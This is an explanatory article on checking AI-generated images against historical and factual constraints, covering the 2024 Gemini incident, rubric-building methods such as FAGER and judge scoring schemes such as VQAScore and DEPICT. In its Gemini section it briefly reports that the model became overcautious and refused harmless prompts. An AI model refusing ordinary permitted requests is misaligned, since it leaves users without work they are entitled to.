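# Checking AI-generated images against historical and factual constraints with vision-language judges

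## Why finished images are checked against the facts of a prompt

An image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. The picture can look convincing and still contain factual errors, such as a medieval farmer wearing a wristwatch or a molecule with an extra atom. One remedy is to have a second model compare the finished picture with the facts the prompt requires, and trigger a correction or a new attempt if the picture doesn't match them. Factual errors in generated pictures gained wide public attention in February 2024 through a batch from Google's chatbot Gemini.

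### Gemini in February 2024

About three weeks after Google added image generation to Gemini, users began posting odd results on X. NBC Boston described screenshots in which a request for a German soldier in 1943 produced a racially diverse group in German uniforms of the era. A request for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" produced another racially diverse group, including a woman. The Associated Press, in *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, mentioned an image of a Black woman as a US founding father, but added that its reporters could not verify which prompts produced the pictures.

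Journalists at The Verge easily reproduced some of these results, but not all, in an article preserved in the AI Incident Database. When they asked for "the Founding Fathers", they got almost exclusively white men. When they asked for "a US senator from the 1800s", the results included what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922. The Verge objected both to the wrong date and to the way such a picture erases the discrimination that kept these women out of the Senate.

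On February 22, 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want variety, but someone who asks for people in a particular historical context should get an accurate picture.

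Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore Gemini's ability to generate images of people within weeks, but it took about six months. When the feature returned in August 2024, at first for paying subscribers in English, Google's *New in Gemini* credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). These pre-release measures lower the odds of a bad picture, but they don't check the particular image a user is about to receive.

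The episode came up again in a US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which cites altered images of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings as a reason to require that language models bought by federal agencies "prioritize historical accuracy". Although its main example concerns images, the order defines language models by their text output and leaves other kinds of AI to later guidance.

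### Why the same instruction helps one prompt and spoils another

Google had applied a diversity intervention, which is an instruction or tuning that makes a generator show people of varied race or gender. Companies had a decent reason to want one, because generators reproduce imbalances in their training images. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which generators tended to draw doctors as men and nurses as women.

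OpenAI had tackled this in July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". With it, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that the system added words like "Black" or "female" to the prompt without showing the user, and that Gemini seemed to do something similar. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* also reported that Gemini rewrote prompts. Google's own post mentions only tuning, so Gemini's exact mechanism is a little uncertain.

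The intervention works for "a doctor" because the prompt doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Real doctors include men and women of every ethnicity, so a varied set of pictures is closer to the truth than twenty white men. But "the signers of the Declaration of Independence" refers to fifty-six known people, all white men, so adding the same words to that prompt contradicts the historical record.

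Neither prompt mentions race or gender, so both appear to meet OpenAI's published trigger, which was the absence of those words. A rule based only on wording cannot distinguish a prompt that leaves race and gender open from one whose historical subject determines them. Wan and colleagues found that two such interventions lowered factual accuracy for historical events by about 11 percent on average.

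### One prompt through the whole check

A factual constraint is something that must be true of a picture for it to match the real time, place, object or people in the prompt. Users leave most of these constraints unstated, and the unstated ones are implied facts. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking and repairing generated images, gives the example of "the Statue of Liberty in 1890". The statue should be copper-brown, because the green patina had not yet formed, but hardly anyone would think to type that. *FAGER* does not count conventions as facts, so a picture of a water molecule must show two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom in a bent arrangement, but the oxygen need not be the red that illustrators often use.

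A picture's rubric is its list of constraints. The judge is the model that checks the picture against the rubric. Here the judge is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The repair loop is the cycle of drawing, judging and correcting.

Given the prompt "a street scene in 1890s Paris", a system built roughly like that of Lim and colleagues would first have a language model write a rubric: a city street, Parisian buildings, horse-drawn traffic, women in long skirts, no Métro entrances (the first line opened in 1900). The language model then turns each item into a short question that should be answered "yes", such as "Is the street free of Métro entrances?" Suppose the generator draws a boulevard with a green ironwork Métro entrance on the corner, presumably because so many pictures of Paris have one. The judge answers each question with yes, no or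 unknown, and fails the picture on that one. Since the rest of the picture is correct, the system has the entrance replaced with a newspaper kiosk. If the generator had drawn a beach, the system would have discarded the picture and started over. The judge then checks the edited picture, and the loop continues until a picture passes or the budget runs out. Lim and colleagues ran only one round of repair in their experiments.

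### Acting before, during and after generation

Checking the finished picture is only one of the places where a system can step in, and it is not the cheapest.

Before generation, a system can rewrite the prompt or add facts to it. Hidden diversity terms are one example. Wan and colleagues propose another, in which a language model recalls who took part in an event, or a search retrieves this from Wikipedia, and the result is added to the generator's instructions. *World-To-Image* (2025) describes an agent that either rewords the prompt or fetches reference pictures from the web, which improved accuracy to the prompt by 8.1 percent on a test set of novel concepts. Commercial products have moved in the same direction. In March 2026, *Gen-Searcher* (2026) reported that only a few proprietary models searched before drawing. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed a month later. It can reason and search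 the web before generating an image, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*, and can also double-check its output, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026).

All this makes a correct picture more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because a generator can be given the right fact and still draw the wrong thing. *ToolArtist* (August 2026) reports that models still often produce plausible but factually wrong images when a prompt has strict factual constraints.

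Intervening during generation is a newer approach. In *Thinking-while-Generating*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a plan made beforehand is fixed once drawing begins, while revising afterwards requires extra rounds of computation. In their system, one model draws the picture in three bands, from the upper background down. Before each band, the model writes a short text about what belongs there. After each band, it can score the result and redraw the band if the score is too low.

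They compared the approaches on a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether colours end up on the right objects. The plain model scored 63.6 on colour. Planning beforehand raised the score to 65.1, revising afterwards to 64.7, and reasoning during generation to 73.1, even without the self-scoring step. The last gain is large, but it is evidence about colours, shapes and textures, not history. Janus-Pro-7B, a fairly small model, both drew the images and criticised them, so the small gain from revision is weak evidence about what a stronger, separate judge could do. Reasoning during generation also requires access to the generator partway through its work, which a customer who only receives finished pictures does not have.

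Only a check of the finished image covers everything the generator actually drew. Even if every fact in the prompt is correct, the Métro entrance can still appear in the image, and no work on the text will reveal it. The check also needs only the generator's output, so one judge can serve many generators, including closed commercial ones.

The check cannot supply facts that the judge lacks. Lim and colleagues instruct their judge to answer from visible evidence alone, without outside knowledge, so the rubric must already contain all the history. If the model that wrote the rubric had left out the Métro, the entrance would have passed. A false item can also make the judge reject an accurate picture. The plausible rule "no motor cars" would do this for 1890s Paris, since motor vehicles drove from Paris to Rouen in a contest in 1894. Lim and colleagues cross-check the rubric against reference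 images to reduce such mistakes, but they concede that errors in early steps still limit the result.

A judge that relies on its own knowledge can get the history wrong too. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports limits in the historical reasoning of ten models, including GPT-5.2, despite their skill at general visual tasks. To catch an anachronism, an object or practice that did not exist in the period depicted, a judge has to notice it and know that it does not belong. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures these two abilities separately, using 1,600 image pairs. A judge that recognizes objects well but knows little about dates would describe the Métro entrance correctly and fail to flag it as an anachronism.

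### Moderation and prompt-following scores

Large image products already check the images they produce, but mostly for something other than factual accuracy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes safety classifiers that screen the prompt and a monitoring model that reviews the final image before the user sees it. The monitor decides whether the image violates OpenAI's policies, for example on violence or sexual content. In a test with prompts designed to provoke forbidden images, an automated grader judged that 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules, and the monitor caught 598 of those, or 87 percent.

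That figure is respectable, but it doesn't measure whether factual errors such as an out-of-place wristwatch are caught. A picture of a Black woman among the signers of the Declaration is historically inaccurate but breaks no rule on violence or sexual content, while an accurate picture of a battlefield may be too gory to show. Moderation applies one standing policy to every picture. A factual check needs a new rubric for each prompt, because a portrait of a woman senator is accurate for 2026 but not for 1850. Moderation also blocks a picture that fails, whereas a factual check is meant to get it fixed.

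Prompt-following scores, which measure how well a picture matches the words of the prompt, come closer, and researchers use them routinely to compare generators. One of them, VQAScore, turns the whole prompt into a single yes-or-no question about the image and takes the probability that a model gives to "yes". This is a simple form of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. Such scores can miss facts that the prompt implies but doesn't state. A green Statue of Liberty matches the words "Statue of Liberty" even when the prompt implies a different colour. When Lim and colleagues tried the prompt "a molecule of ethanol", VQAScore rated wrong molecules above the right one.

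In a broader comparison, they paired a real image with a faulty one from the generator DALL-E 3 for each of 99 history prompts, and counted how often the real image scored at least as high as the faulty one. It did so for 53 percent of the prompts with VQAScore, 72 percent with FineGRAIN, a newer score that covers 27 kinds of failure, and 83 percent with their own rubric-based check.

The test favors their method because it counts a tie as a success. A judge that gave every picture the same score would get 100 percent. Averaging a handful of yes-or-no answers produces ties fairly often, while a score based on a continuous probability almost never ties, so some of the gap between 53 and 83 may come from ties. Ties are unlikely to explain VQAScore's low figure, though, because it had hardly any. It picked the real historical image about as often as random guessing would.

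## Turning a prompt into facts that can be checked

A prompt supplies very few of the facts that a rubric needs. "The Statue of Liberty in 1890" specifies only a statue and a year, but it implies the copper-brown colour, the torch in the right hand, the tablet in the left and the seven spikes on the crown. More specific prompts imply more. Lim and colleagues compare "three dogs", which requires only animals that look like dogs, with "three French bulldogs", which also requires the face and build of that breed.

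The rubric also has to cover facts stated in the prompt, because generators often miss them. For *KnowVis*, a benchmark of world knowledge for image generators, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 240 prompts to spell out the relevant details. Most pictures still failed at least one required check, though the share that passed them all rose from 27 to 41 percent.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *WorldGenBench*, another benchmark of this kind, that vision-language models asked for an overall score tend to reward a general resemblance and overlook factual errors. A rubric makes the judge look for each item separately. The items must be specific to the prompt, unlike the general questions in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), such as whether the text in a picture is legible.

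### How FAGER builds a rubric

For their system, FAGER, Lim and colleagues define a fact as something people can verify objectively from what an image shows, with the help of reliable sources if necessary. This excludes true statements that no picture could confirm, such as a statue's weight, and conventions of depiction, such as colouring oxygen atoms red or labelling hydrogen atoms with an H. Sepia, common in pictures of the 1890s, would be a historical equivalent, so a full-colour street scene from that decade is no less accurate.

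The first step is a proposal. A language model (GPT-5.4-mini) reads the prompt, keeps whatever it states, and adds the visible facts that a faithful picture would need. It sorts them into three levels:

- Level 1 is the main subject and the overall scene. Is this the Statue of Liberty, or at least something like it?
- Level 2 is the parts and attributes that identify the subject, such as the copper colour and the raised arm.
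- Level 3 is fine detail, such as the number of spikes or the inscription "JULY IV MDCCLXXVI" on the tablet.

Separately, a small vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-8B) takes one or more reference images from existing datasets or Google Image Search and lists the visible details. Its instructions forbid adding outside knowledge. This step covers facts the language model never learned and details that are hard to describe without an image, such as the exact design of a product's packaging.

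GPT-5.4-mini then acts as a verifier and merges the two lists. The prompt determines what the picture must contain, and the reference image only helps establish how those things look. The verifier adds identifying features that the proposal missed. It drops items that are unnecessary, impossible to see, merely conventional, or incidental to one photograph. It also records each addition and removal, so a person can see why an item is on the list.

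Finally, the language model turns each surviving fact into exactly one short yes-or-no question. The wording matters because a picture can lose points twice for the same doubt. If the question is "Is the apple on the table?" and the judge can't tell whether the object is an apple, it may answer "no", even though a separate question already covers that. FAGER would use "Is the main object on the table?" instead.

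For historical prompts, the reference image is likely to introduce errors. Nearly every colour photograph of the Statue of Liberty shows it green. The verifier should discard that colour for a prompt set in 1890, but this requires knowing roughly when the copper turned green. The same model generated the original proposal, so a gap in its knowledge will probably affect both steps. Lim and colleagues tested the pipeline only as a whole, so it is hard to tell how many false items the verifier catches.

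### Where the facts come from

The easiest way to get checkable facts is to have a language model write them from memory. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o draft ten items for each of 1,072 prompts, about two thirds of which concerned the history, culture and geography of 244 countries and regions. Human reviewers then checked the lists and kept an average of 9.65 items per prompt. This suggests the drafts were mostly usable, but reviewers can spot a false item more easily than a missing one, so the figure is weak evidence of how much GPT-4o left out.

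Another approach starts from pictures known to be right. Lim, Choi and Shim (2025) introduce one such method, I-HallA, in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*. They took 200 prompts from science and history textbooks and paired each with a factual picture, usually the textbook's own figure. They showed GPT-4o each prompt with the factual picture and, separately, with a faulty one from DALL-E 3, and prompted it to classify the picture as factual or not and explain why. They kept an explanation only if the verdict was correct, and ten people edited the results. GPT-4o then used the explanations to write five multiple-choice questions per prompt.

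I-HallA's main advantage is that its questions target mistakes a generator has actually made. For example, one prompt is for comb-pattern pottery from 8000 BCE. If the judge is asked only what pattern the pot has, it answers "comb" for both the real pot and the generated one. I-HallA's question about surface features distinguishes them, because the real pot has scratches and the generated one has circular motifs.

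The method also showed that GPT-4o's historical knowledge was unreliable. Over five attempts, the model misjudged 40 of the 200 history pictures at least four times, compared with 24 of the 200 science pictures. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but someone still has to supply the explanation when the model can't.

A model's memory is weakest on recent events and obscure subjects, but a system can search for those facts instead. In *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ORIG, a system that breaks a prompt into smaller questions, searches Google for text and images, filters the results, and repeats until it judges that it has enough information. They tested it on prompts that models had failed to draw correctly from memory. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image satisfied 34.6 percent of the checks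 when given the original prompt, 41.4 percent when GPT-5 expanded the prompt from memory, and 51.4 percent when ORIG expanded it with search results.

ORIG gives its facts to the generator rather than to a judge, so those scores are only indirect evidence about rubrics. Its search coverage is more relevant. The search results contained about 75 percent of the facts that human annotators had listed, with almost no difference between a limit of two search rounds and a limit of three (75.0 against 75.1 percent). A rubric built from the same searches would lack about a quarter of those facts, at least on prompts this difficult.

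Image search also helped more with appearance, while text search helped more with time and sequence. Averaged over three generators, searching only for images raised accuracy on appearance by 15.4 points, compared with 12.3 for searching only for text. On time and sequence, text search raised accuracy by 15.6 points and image search by 11.4. A photograph shows what a tram looks like but often not when the city bought it, so a rubric about period probably needs written sources more than pictures.

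Yu and colleagues use retrieval to write the rubric. The model that writes their questions must search the web for obscure historical details, unfamiliar specialist knowledge and events after its training. For things like regional costumes, it also fetches reference images from Wikimedia Commons, and people review the result. Each question comes with a note that gives the judge background and lists acceptable variants. Removing the notes, the reference images and the topic labels lowered the judge's accuracy by only about two percentage points. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training may already have covered most of what the notes contained.

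Some facts are best known to the people who use the thing depicted. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held online workshops with 27 people, some of them blind and low-vision people in the UK and the others residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed real and generated pictures of six objects, including a guide cane and a racing boat, and said what a proper picture must show. The researchers turned what they said into five to ten yes-or-no criteria per object.

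GPT-4o also wrote rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, largely matched the community's. The one for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing by touch, required a "display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person and uncharacteristic of the device. The one for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. The good and bad rubrics had the same format, so a developer without the relevant experience would struggle to tell them apart.

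Community rubrics mix facts with preferences. Braille notetakers come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary QWERTY one, but the blind participants preferred to see the braille version. A rubric that required a braille keyboard would reject accurate pictures of QWERTY notetakers. That requirement may be reasonable for a charity's brochure, but it isn't a fact in FAGER's sense. Participants also disagreed over a third of the workshop pictures. Johnson and colleagues left out strongly contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape on it. Community rubrics are also unavailable for most historical scenes, because no one from the period is alive to consult.

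### When the historical facts don't apply

Before enforcing a fact, the system has to determine whether the user wants it enforced. *The Fabrication of Reality and Fantasy* (2024) divides its test prompts into realistic and imaginative ones. The imaginative prompts include counterfactual scenes, role reversals and an octopus playing chess, and a marine biology rubric would be useless for judging the octopus image.

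*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) gives the judge different instructions for factual and counterfactual prompts. For a factual prompt, the judge compares the picture with factual criteria and common sense. For a counterfactual prompt, it checks that the picture breaks the normal rules as requested, and gives zero if the picture shows the ordinary version instead. A picture of an apple falling downwards could pass under the factual instructions and fail under the counterfactual ones.

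Turning factual checks on or off for the whole prompt is too crude for most historical requests. Someone who asks for "the signers of the Declaration of Independence, all as women" has changed one fact, so the clothes should still be from the eighteenth century and nobody should be wearing a wristwatch. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives its judge of written answers a more flexible rule. If the question deliberately sets up a hypothetical, such as a fantasy world where water boils at 10 degrees, that context overrides world knowledge. Applied to a rubric, the rule would remove only the items that conflict with the user's explicit words.

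The same approach handles satire and re-enactments fairly well. For "Napoleon checking his phone", the phone becomes a required item and the requirements for his uniform don't change. "A re-enactment of the Battle of Gettysburg in 2019" is set in 2019, so spectators may hold up phones, but the participants still need Civil War uniforms.

The rubric has to come from the prompt as the user typed it. If the model that writes the rubric is given a version with hidden diversity terms added, it will treat them as a deliberate request to change who is depicted, and the judge will accept the errors those terms introduce.

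Other prompts are ambiguous. Yu and colleagues rejected a request for clock faces showing Tokyo and Los Angeles "in the morning" because it doesn't say which city's morning is meant. Benchmark designers can discard such prompts, but a commercial product has to ask the user or accept more than one reading.

The evidence for some scenes is thin or disputed. Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?*, where they turned 82 oral-history interviews from diaspora communities into sequences of images. Their system may not distort hard anchors (dates, places, names and relationships), but it may invent sensory detail that stays within the scope of the testimony. If a speaker remembers a harbour in the 1950s, the harbour and the decade are fixed, but the generator can choose the colour of the boats. An AI judge rated how well the pipelines followed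 both rules, and the researchers have not yet checked those ratings with historians or the communities. Separating anchors from sensory detail is still useful for any scene with patchy records.

### Required, plausible and open items

This suggests that a rubric should label each item as *required*, *plausible* or *open*. A required item must be true of the picture. A plausible item may be missing, but it must be correct if it appears. The evidence or the prompt leaves an open item undecided, so the judge shouldn't test it.

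Yu and colleagues already use something close to the first two. Their "required" items determine whether a picture is correct, while their "optional" items cover things that generators often add unasked, like labels, arrows or background scenery. The judge marks an absent optional item as not applicable and fails one that is present but wrong. A missing optional item can lower a separate score for richness of detail, but it doesn't make the picture incorrect.

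The rubric for a torii, the gate at the entrance to a Japanese shrine, shows how a single item can allow for variation. The top beam may be curved or straight, and the gate may be vermilion, bare wood or stone, but a Chinese-style archway fails.

WorldGenBench, by contrast, counts every item equally. One of its prompts describes a farmer in Afghanistan's Bamiyan Valley in late autumn 2001, looking at the remains of the Great Buddha. Its checklist includes blast damage to the niches where the Buddhas stood, traditional Hazara dress, and terraces with stone edging. The blast damage is clearly required, because the Taliban had blown up the statues earlier that year. The dress is plausible rather than required. Many farmers in the valley would have worn it, but a picture of one in a second-hand jacket would not be false. The prompt leaves the weather open. Similarly, for a crowd, estimates of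 historical demographics may support a likely mix of people but seldom settle what any one person looked like.

A rubric can't list every anachronism that an image might contain. The HistVis benchmark has a language model list the likely ones in advance. Yu and colleagues' system instead checks the finished image for elements that the rubric doesn't cover and writes new items about how they should look. They use these "additional" items for analysis and to improve later rubrics, but leave them out of the scores. In a repair loop, the same step might catch an anachronism that the rubric missed, such as a wristwatch.

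### A rubric for the Statue of Liberty in 1890

The following eight questions show what a finished rubric might look like. The first six come from facts that Lim and colleagues list for this prompt, and the last two are about the surroundings.

| Question | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does the picture show the Statue of Liberty or a very similar statue? | 1 | Required |
| Is the main figure copper-brown? | 2 | Required |
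| Is the figure's right arm raised with a torch? | 2 | Required |
| Is the figure's left hand holding a tablet? | 2 | Required |
| Does the crown have seven spikes? | 3 | Required |
| Does the tablet read "JULY IV MDCCLXXVI"? | 3 | Plausible: skip if too small to read |
| Do the ships look like ships of the period? | 3 | Plausible: skip if there are none |
| Is the background free of glass skyscrapers? | 3 | Required |

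The weather, the viewpoint and the number of visitors are open, so they get no question.

FAGER has no status column and would treat all eight questions alike. It averages the answers, counting "unknown" as half a point, and accepts a picture that scores above 95 out of 100. Suppose an accurate picture shows the statue from across the harbour, with the inscription too small to read. If the other seven answers earn full points, the picture scores 93.75 and FAGER sends it for editing. If the status column marks the inscription as only plausible, that question is dropped and the picture passes.

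A false item does more damage. Suppose the last question were "Is the flame of the torch gold?" A modern reference photograph would support it, but the gold leaf was added in the 1986 restoration. Every accurate picture of the statue in 1890 would now score at most 87.5 and fail. The system would then trigger an edit to gild the flame, and the picture would pass because it had been made wrong. Running the check again may correct a judge's misreading of a picture, but it would repeat this error because the question itself is wrong.

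Even if each item had only a 2 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, about 15 percent of eight-item rubrics would contain at least one false item.

Lim and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem. The rubric for one of their test prompts included a check for whether the visible station name contained the word "Alexanderplatz". The name wasn't visible in the real photograph, which scored 0.75, while the generated picture scored 1.00. The item wasn't false, but the rubric required a detail that was only plausible.

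I-HallA's results suggest that such problems are common. The factual history pictures scored 87 percent on average, but only 53 percent of them passed all five questions. That is close to what independent errors would produce, since 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. Lim, Choi and Shim suspect both flawed questions and mistakes by the judge. A system that required five correct answers would have rejected nearly half of the pictures chosen as examples of accuracy.

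An easy precaution is to test a rubric on a real photograph before using it on generated pictures, and to re-examine any item that the photograph fails. This would have exposed the Alexanderplatz question but not the gold flame, because photographs of the statue from 1890 are in black and white.

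## How the judge examines an image and scores it

Even with a rubric, a system's designers must choose how the judge will examine an image and how its answers will determine whether to keep, edit or discard the image. Researchers have tried five main designs, some of which don't use a rubric.

| Design | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Picture and prompt | A rating, often with a comment | Most pictures get a similar, high rating |
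| Probability of "yes" | Picture and one question containing the whole prompt | A number from 0 to 1 | Small errors barely change it, and it doesn't locate them |
| Many questions | Picture and a list of short questions | An answer to each, then a total | Poor or missing questions |
| Two-picture comparison | Picture and a reference picture | A similarity score or a preference | Harmless differences count as errors |
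| Caption and text judge | Picture for the captioner, caption for a text-only model | A verdict on the caption | The caption omits the detail that matters |

### One number for the whole picture

The simplest design is to show a model the picture and the prompt and ask for a rating from 0 to 100. *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) criticizes such judges for often giving similar ratings, like 90, to most pictures whether or not they match the prompt. A pass mark can't separate accurate pictures from faulty ones if both get about 90.

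VQAScore also produces one number, but it doesn't ask the model to name one. It relies on the fact that a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, define it as follows:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

Two pictures that would both get a plain "yes" can therefore score 0.97 and 0.71. The method works with any model that exposes these probabilities.

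Each example in the Winoground benchmark has two pictures and two captions that describe similar things in different arrangements, and a method must match all of them correctly. VQAScore solved 46 percent of the examples with a model trained for the purpose, while two methods that asked GPT-4 Vision for a rating solved 36 and 35 percent. Random guessing would solve 17 percent, and people solved 86 percent. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) ran VQAScore with the newer Qwen3.5-27B and got 75.5 percent.

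A better model doesn't necessarily fix the problem with implied facts, though. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tried a prompt about someone striking a drum that has sand on it. The sand should fly up, and only one of five generators drew that. VQAScore gave the correct picture 0.909 but scored two of the wrong ones higher, at 0.967 and 0.954. They also noticed that, for some kinds of error, a judge that has seen the prompt is more likely to confirm that the picture matches it. VQAScore always shows the judge the prompt.

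### Many small questions

For *TIFA*, an early question-based method, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 pick out the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. For the "three" in "three dogs", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the second with a choice of answers. Another language model then answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the system drops any question on which the two models disagree. Finally, a vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match:

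TIFA score = matching answers / number of questions

This score had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the rankings agreed perfectly. CLIPScore, an older measure of general similarity between a picture and a text, had a correlation of 0.33.

A judge can contradict itself when it answers a list of questions about an image. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) found judges that said there was no motorcycle in the picture and then said the motorcycle was blue. Their method limits each question to one fact, avoids duplicates, and records which questions depend on the answers to others. If the judge finds no motorcycle, the system skips the question about its colour. In a manual check on 30 prompts, 97.5 percent of the method's questions were unique, compared with 65.4 percent of TIFA's.

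FineGRAIN, a later form of this approach, targets mistakes that image generators are known to make. Hayes and colleagues wrote a question template for each of 27 kinds of failure. For a prompt about a red sheep driving a white car, a language model fills in the template for colours, and a vision-language model answers the resulting question, "What color is the sheep?" The language model then compares that answer with the prompt and produces a verdict, a score and an explanation. Because the question doesn't mention red, the vision-language model can't just repeat the colour from the prompt.

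FineGRAIN's verdicts matched human ones 67.4 percent of the time, against 57.7 percent for VQAScore with a pass mark of 0.9. This is less impressive than it sounds. People judged only about a third of the full set of pictures correct, so a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with them about 67 percent of the time. (The comparison seems to cover a subset of prompts that some generators passed and others failed, where rejecting everything would probably do worse.)

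Asking many questions about an image may not work better than asking one. Lin and colleagues ran both methods on the same model. VQAScore, which asks one question, solved 46 percent of Winoground, while Davidsonian Scene Graph, which asks many, solved under 10 percent, which is worse than guessing. Splitting up the prompt had lost some of its meaning. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", one of the questions was "is there another person?", and the answer is yes even if the wrong person is angry.

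Ramos and colleagues found VQAScore and question-based scoring more evenly matched when using Qwen3.5-27B. On prompts from professional designers, VQAScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.70, against 0.55 for a question-based score. On TIFA's own prompts, the question-based score was slightly ahead, at 0.76 against 0.74. Questions probably suit a historical rubric better than they suit Winoground, because the rubric is mostly a list of separate facts rather than a test of who is doing what to whom. Questions also identify which item failed, and a repair step needs that information.

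### When the right answer is "no"

Most question-based scores assume that "yes" is always the right answer, which can fail badly when a prompt says that something is absent. Ramos and colleagues tested such prompts and found that a question-based score that averages the probability of "yes" was right 19 percent of the time, while VQAScore was right 85 percent of the time. The right answer to 87 percent of the questions written for negated captions was "no", so an accurate picture lost points on those questions.

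Their remedy is to have the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone, and to score how far the answers agree:

agreement = P(yes from picture) × P(yes from prompt) + P(no from picture) × P(no from prompt)

Take the prompt "a Paris street with no cars" and the question "Are there any cars?" Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 from the picture and 0.98 from the prompt, with the rest on "yes". The old rule would score the picture at 0.05. The new one gives 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.93. This change alone raised accuracy on negations from 19 to 88 percent. The full method, DEPICT, also gives less weight to questions that the prompt doesn't settle, and averages the result with VQAScore.

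Negation matters a lot for historical images because every anachronism is something that should be absent. In FAGER, Lim and colleagues handle this by wording questions so that "yes" is the right answer, as in "Is the street free of Métro entrances?" This works as long as the question writer words every question that way. If it writes "Is there a Métro entrance?" instead, the judge correctly answers "no" and the image loses a full point.

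DEPICT's remedy would not transfer easily to implied facts. The words "1890s Paris" don't mention the Métro, so a model answering from the prompt alone would have to supply the first line's opening date itself. If its answer was uncertain, DEPICT would give the question little weight, and the anachronism would hardly affect the score. Storing the expected answer with each rubric item would be simpler and safer.

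### Comparing pictures and reading captions

A judge can also compare the generated image with a reference image. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) uses such a judge for images of text. The judge must compare only the visible text, without correcting errors or inferring missing words, and choose the lower score when uncertain.

Strictness makes sense there because the target is an exact sentence. Two accurate pictures of an 1890s boulevard could differ in viewpoint, weather and the number of carriages, so a strict comparison would penalize differences that don't matter. FAGER avoids this by using the reference picture only to write the rubric.

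A judge can also choose among candidate images. Lin describes generating three and keeping the one with the highest VQAScore, which improved DALL-E 3's results on difficult prompts. But the highest-scoring image may still contain an error, such as a medieval farmer wearing a wristwatch, so the judge also needs a minimum score below which it rejects even the best candidate.

In the last design, a vision-language model writes a caption for the image, and a text-only model compares the caption with the requirements. This allows a developer to use a strong text model as the judge, and if the captioner isn't given the prompt, the prompt can't bias its description. But the captioner has no information about which details will matter, so it can leave them out. Hu and colleagues cite captions like "a field of grass with trees in the background", which omits the main content of the picture. In their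 tests, caption-based scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.34.

Captioners have improved since 2023, but answering questions from a caption is still less accurate than answering from the picture. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 33,000 multiple-choice questions on 657 pictures. Models answered from the pictures, and a text-only model answered from those models' captions. Accuracy was 9 to 16 percentage points lower with captions from strong commercial models, and 11 to 32 points lower with captions from open ones. A wristwatch on a figure in a crowd is the sort of detail that a caption would leave out. Targeted questions, as in FineGRAIN, reduce this risk because someone has chosen in advance which details to check.

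### FAGER's scoring rule

FAGER's judge answers every question with "yes" (1 point), "unknown" (half a point) or "no" (0 points), and adds a one-sentence reason based on what it can see. The system then follows these steps:

1. The judge answers only the Level 1 questions, about the main subject and scene. If their average is below 20 out of 100, the system discards the picture and generates a new one.
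2. Otherwise the judge answers the remaining questions, and the system averages all the answers.
3. If the total exceeds 95, the system keeps the picture. If not, it sends the picture for editing.

The eight-question rubric for the Statue of Liberty in 1890 has a single Level 1 question. If the generator draws a beach with no statue, the answer is "no", the Level 1 score is 0, and the system starts again without checking for spikes or tablets.

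Suppose the statue is there but green, and the inscription is too small to read. The judge gives six "yes" answers, one "no" for the colour and one "unknown" for the inscription. The score is (6 + 0 + 0.5) / 8, or 81.25 out of 100, so the system requests an edit such as "change the statue color to copper-brown".

If the edit works, the picture has seven "yes" answers and one "unknown". As the previous section showed, this scores 93.75 and still fails. Nothing visible is wrong any more, so another edit could only enlarge the tablet or change something that was already right.

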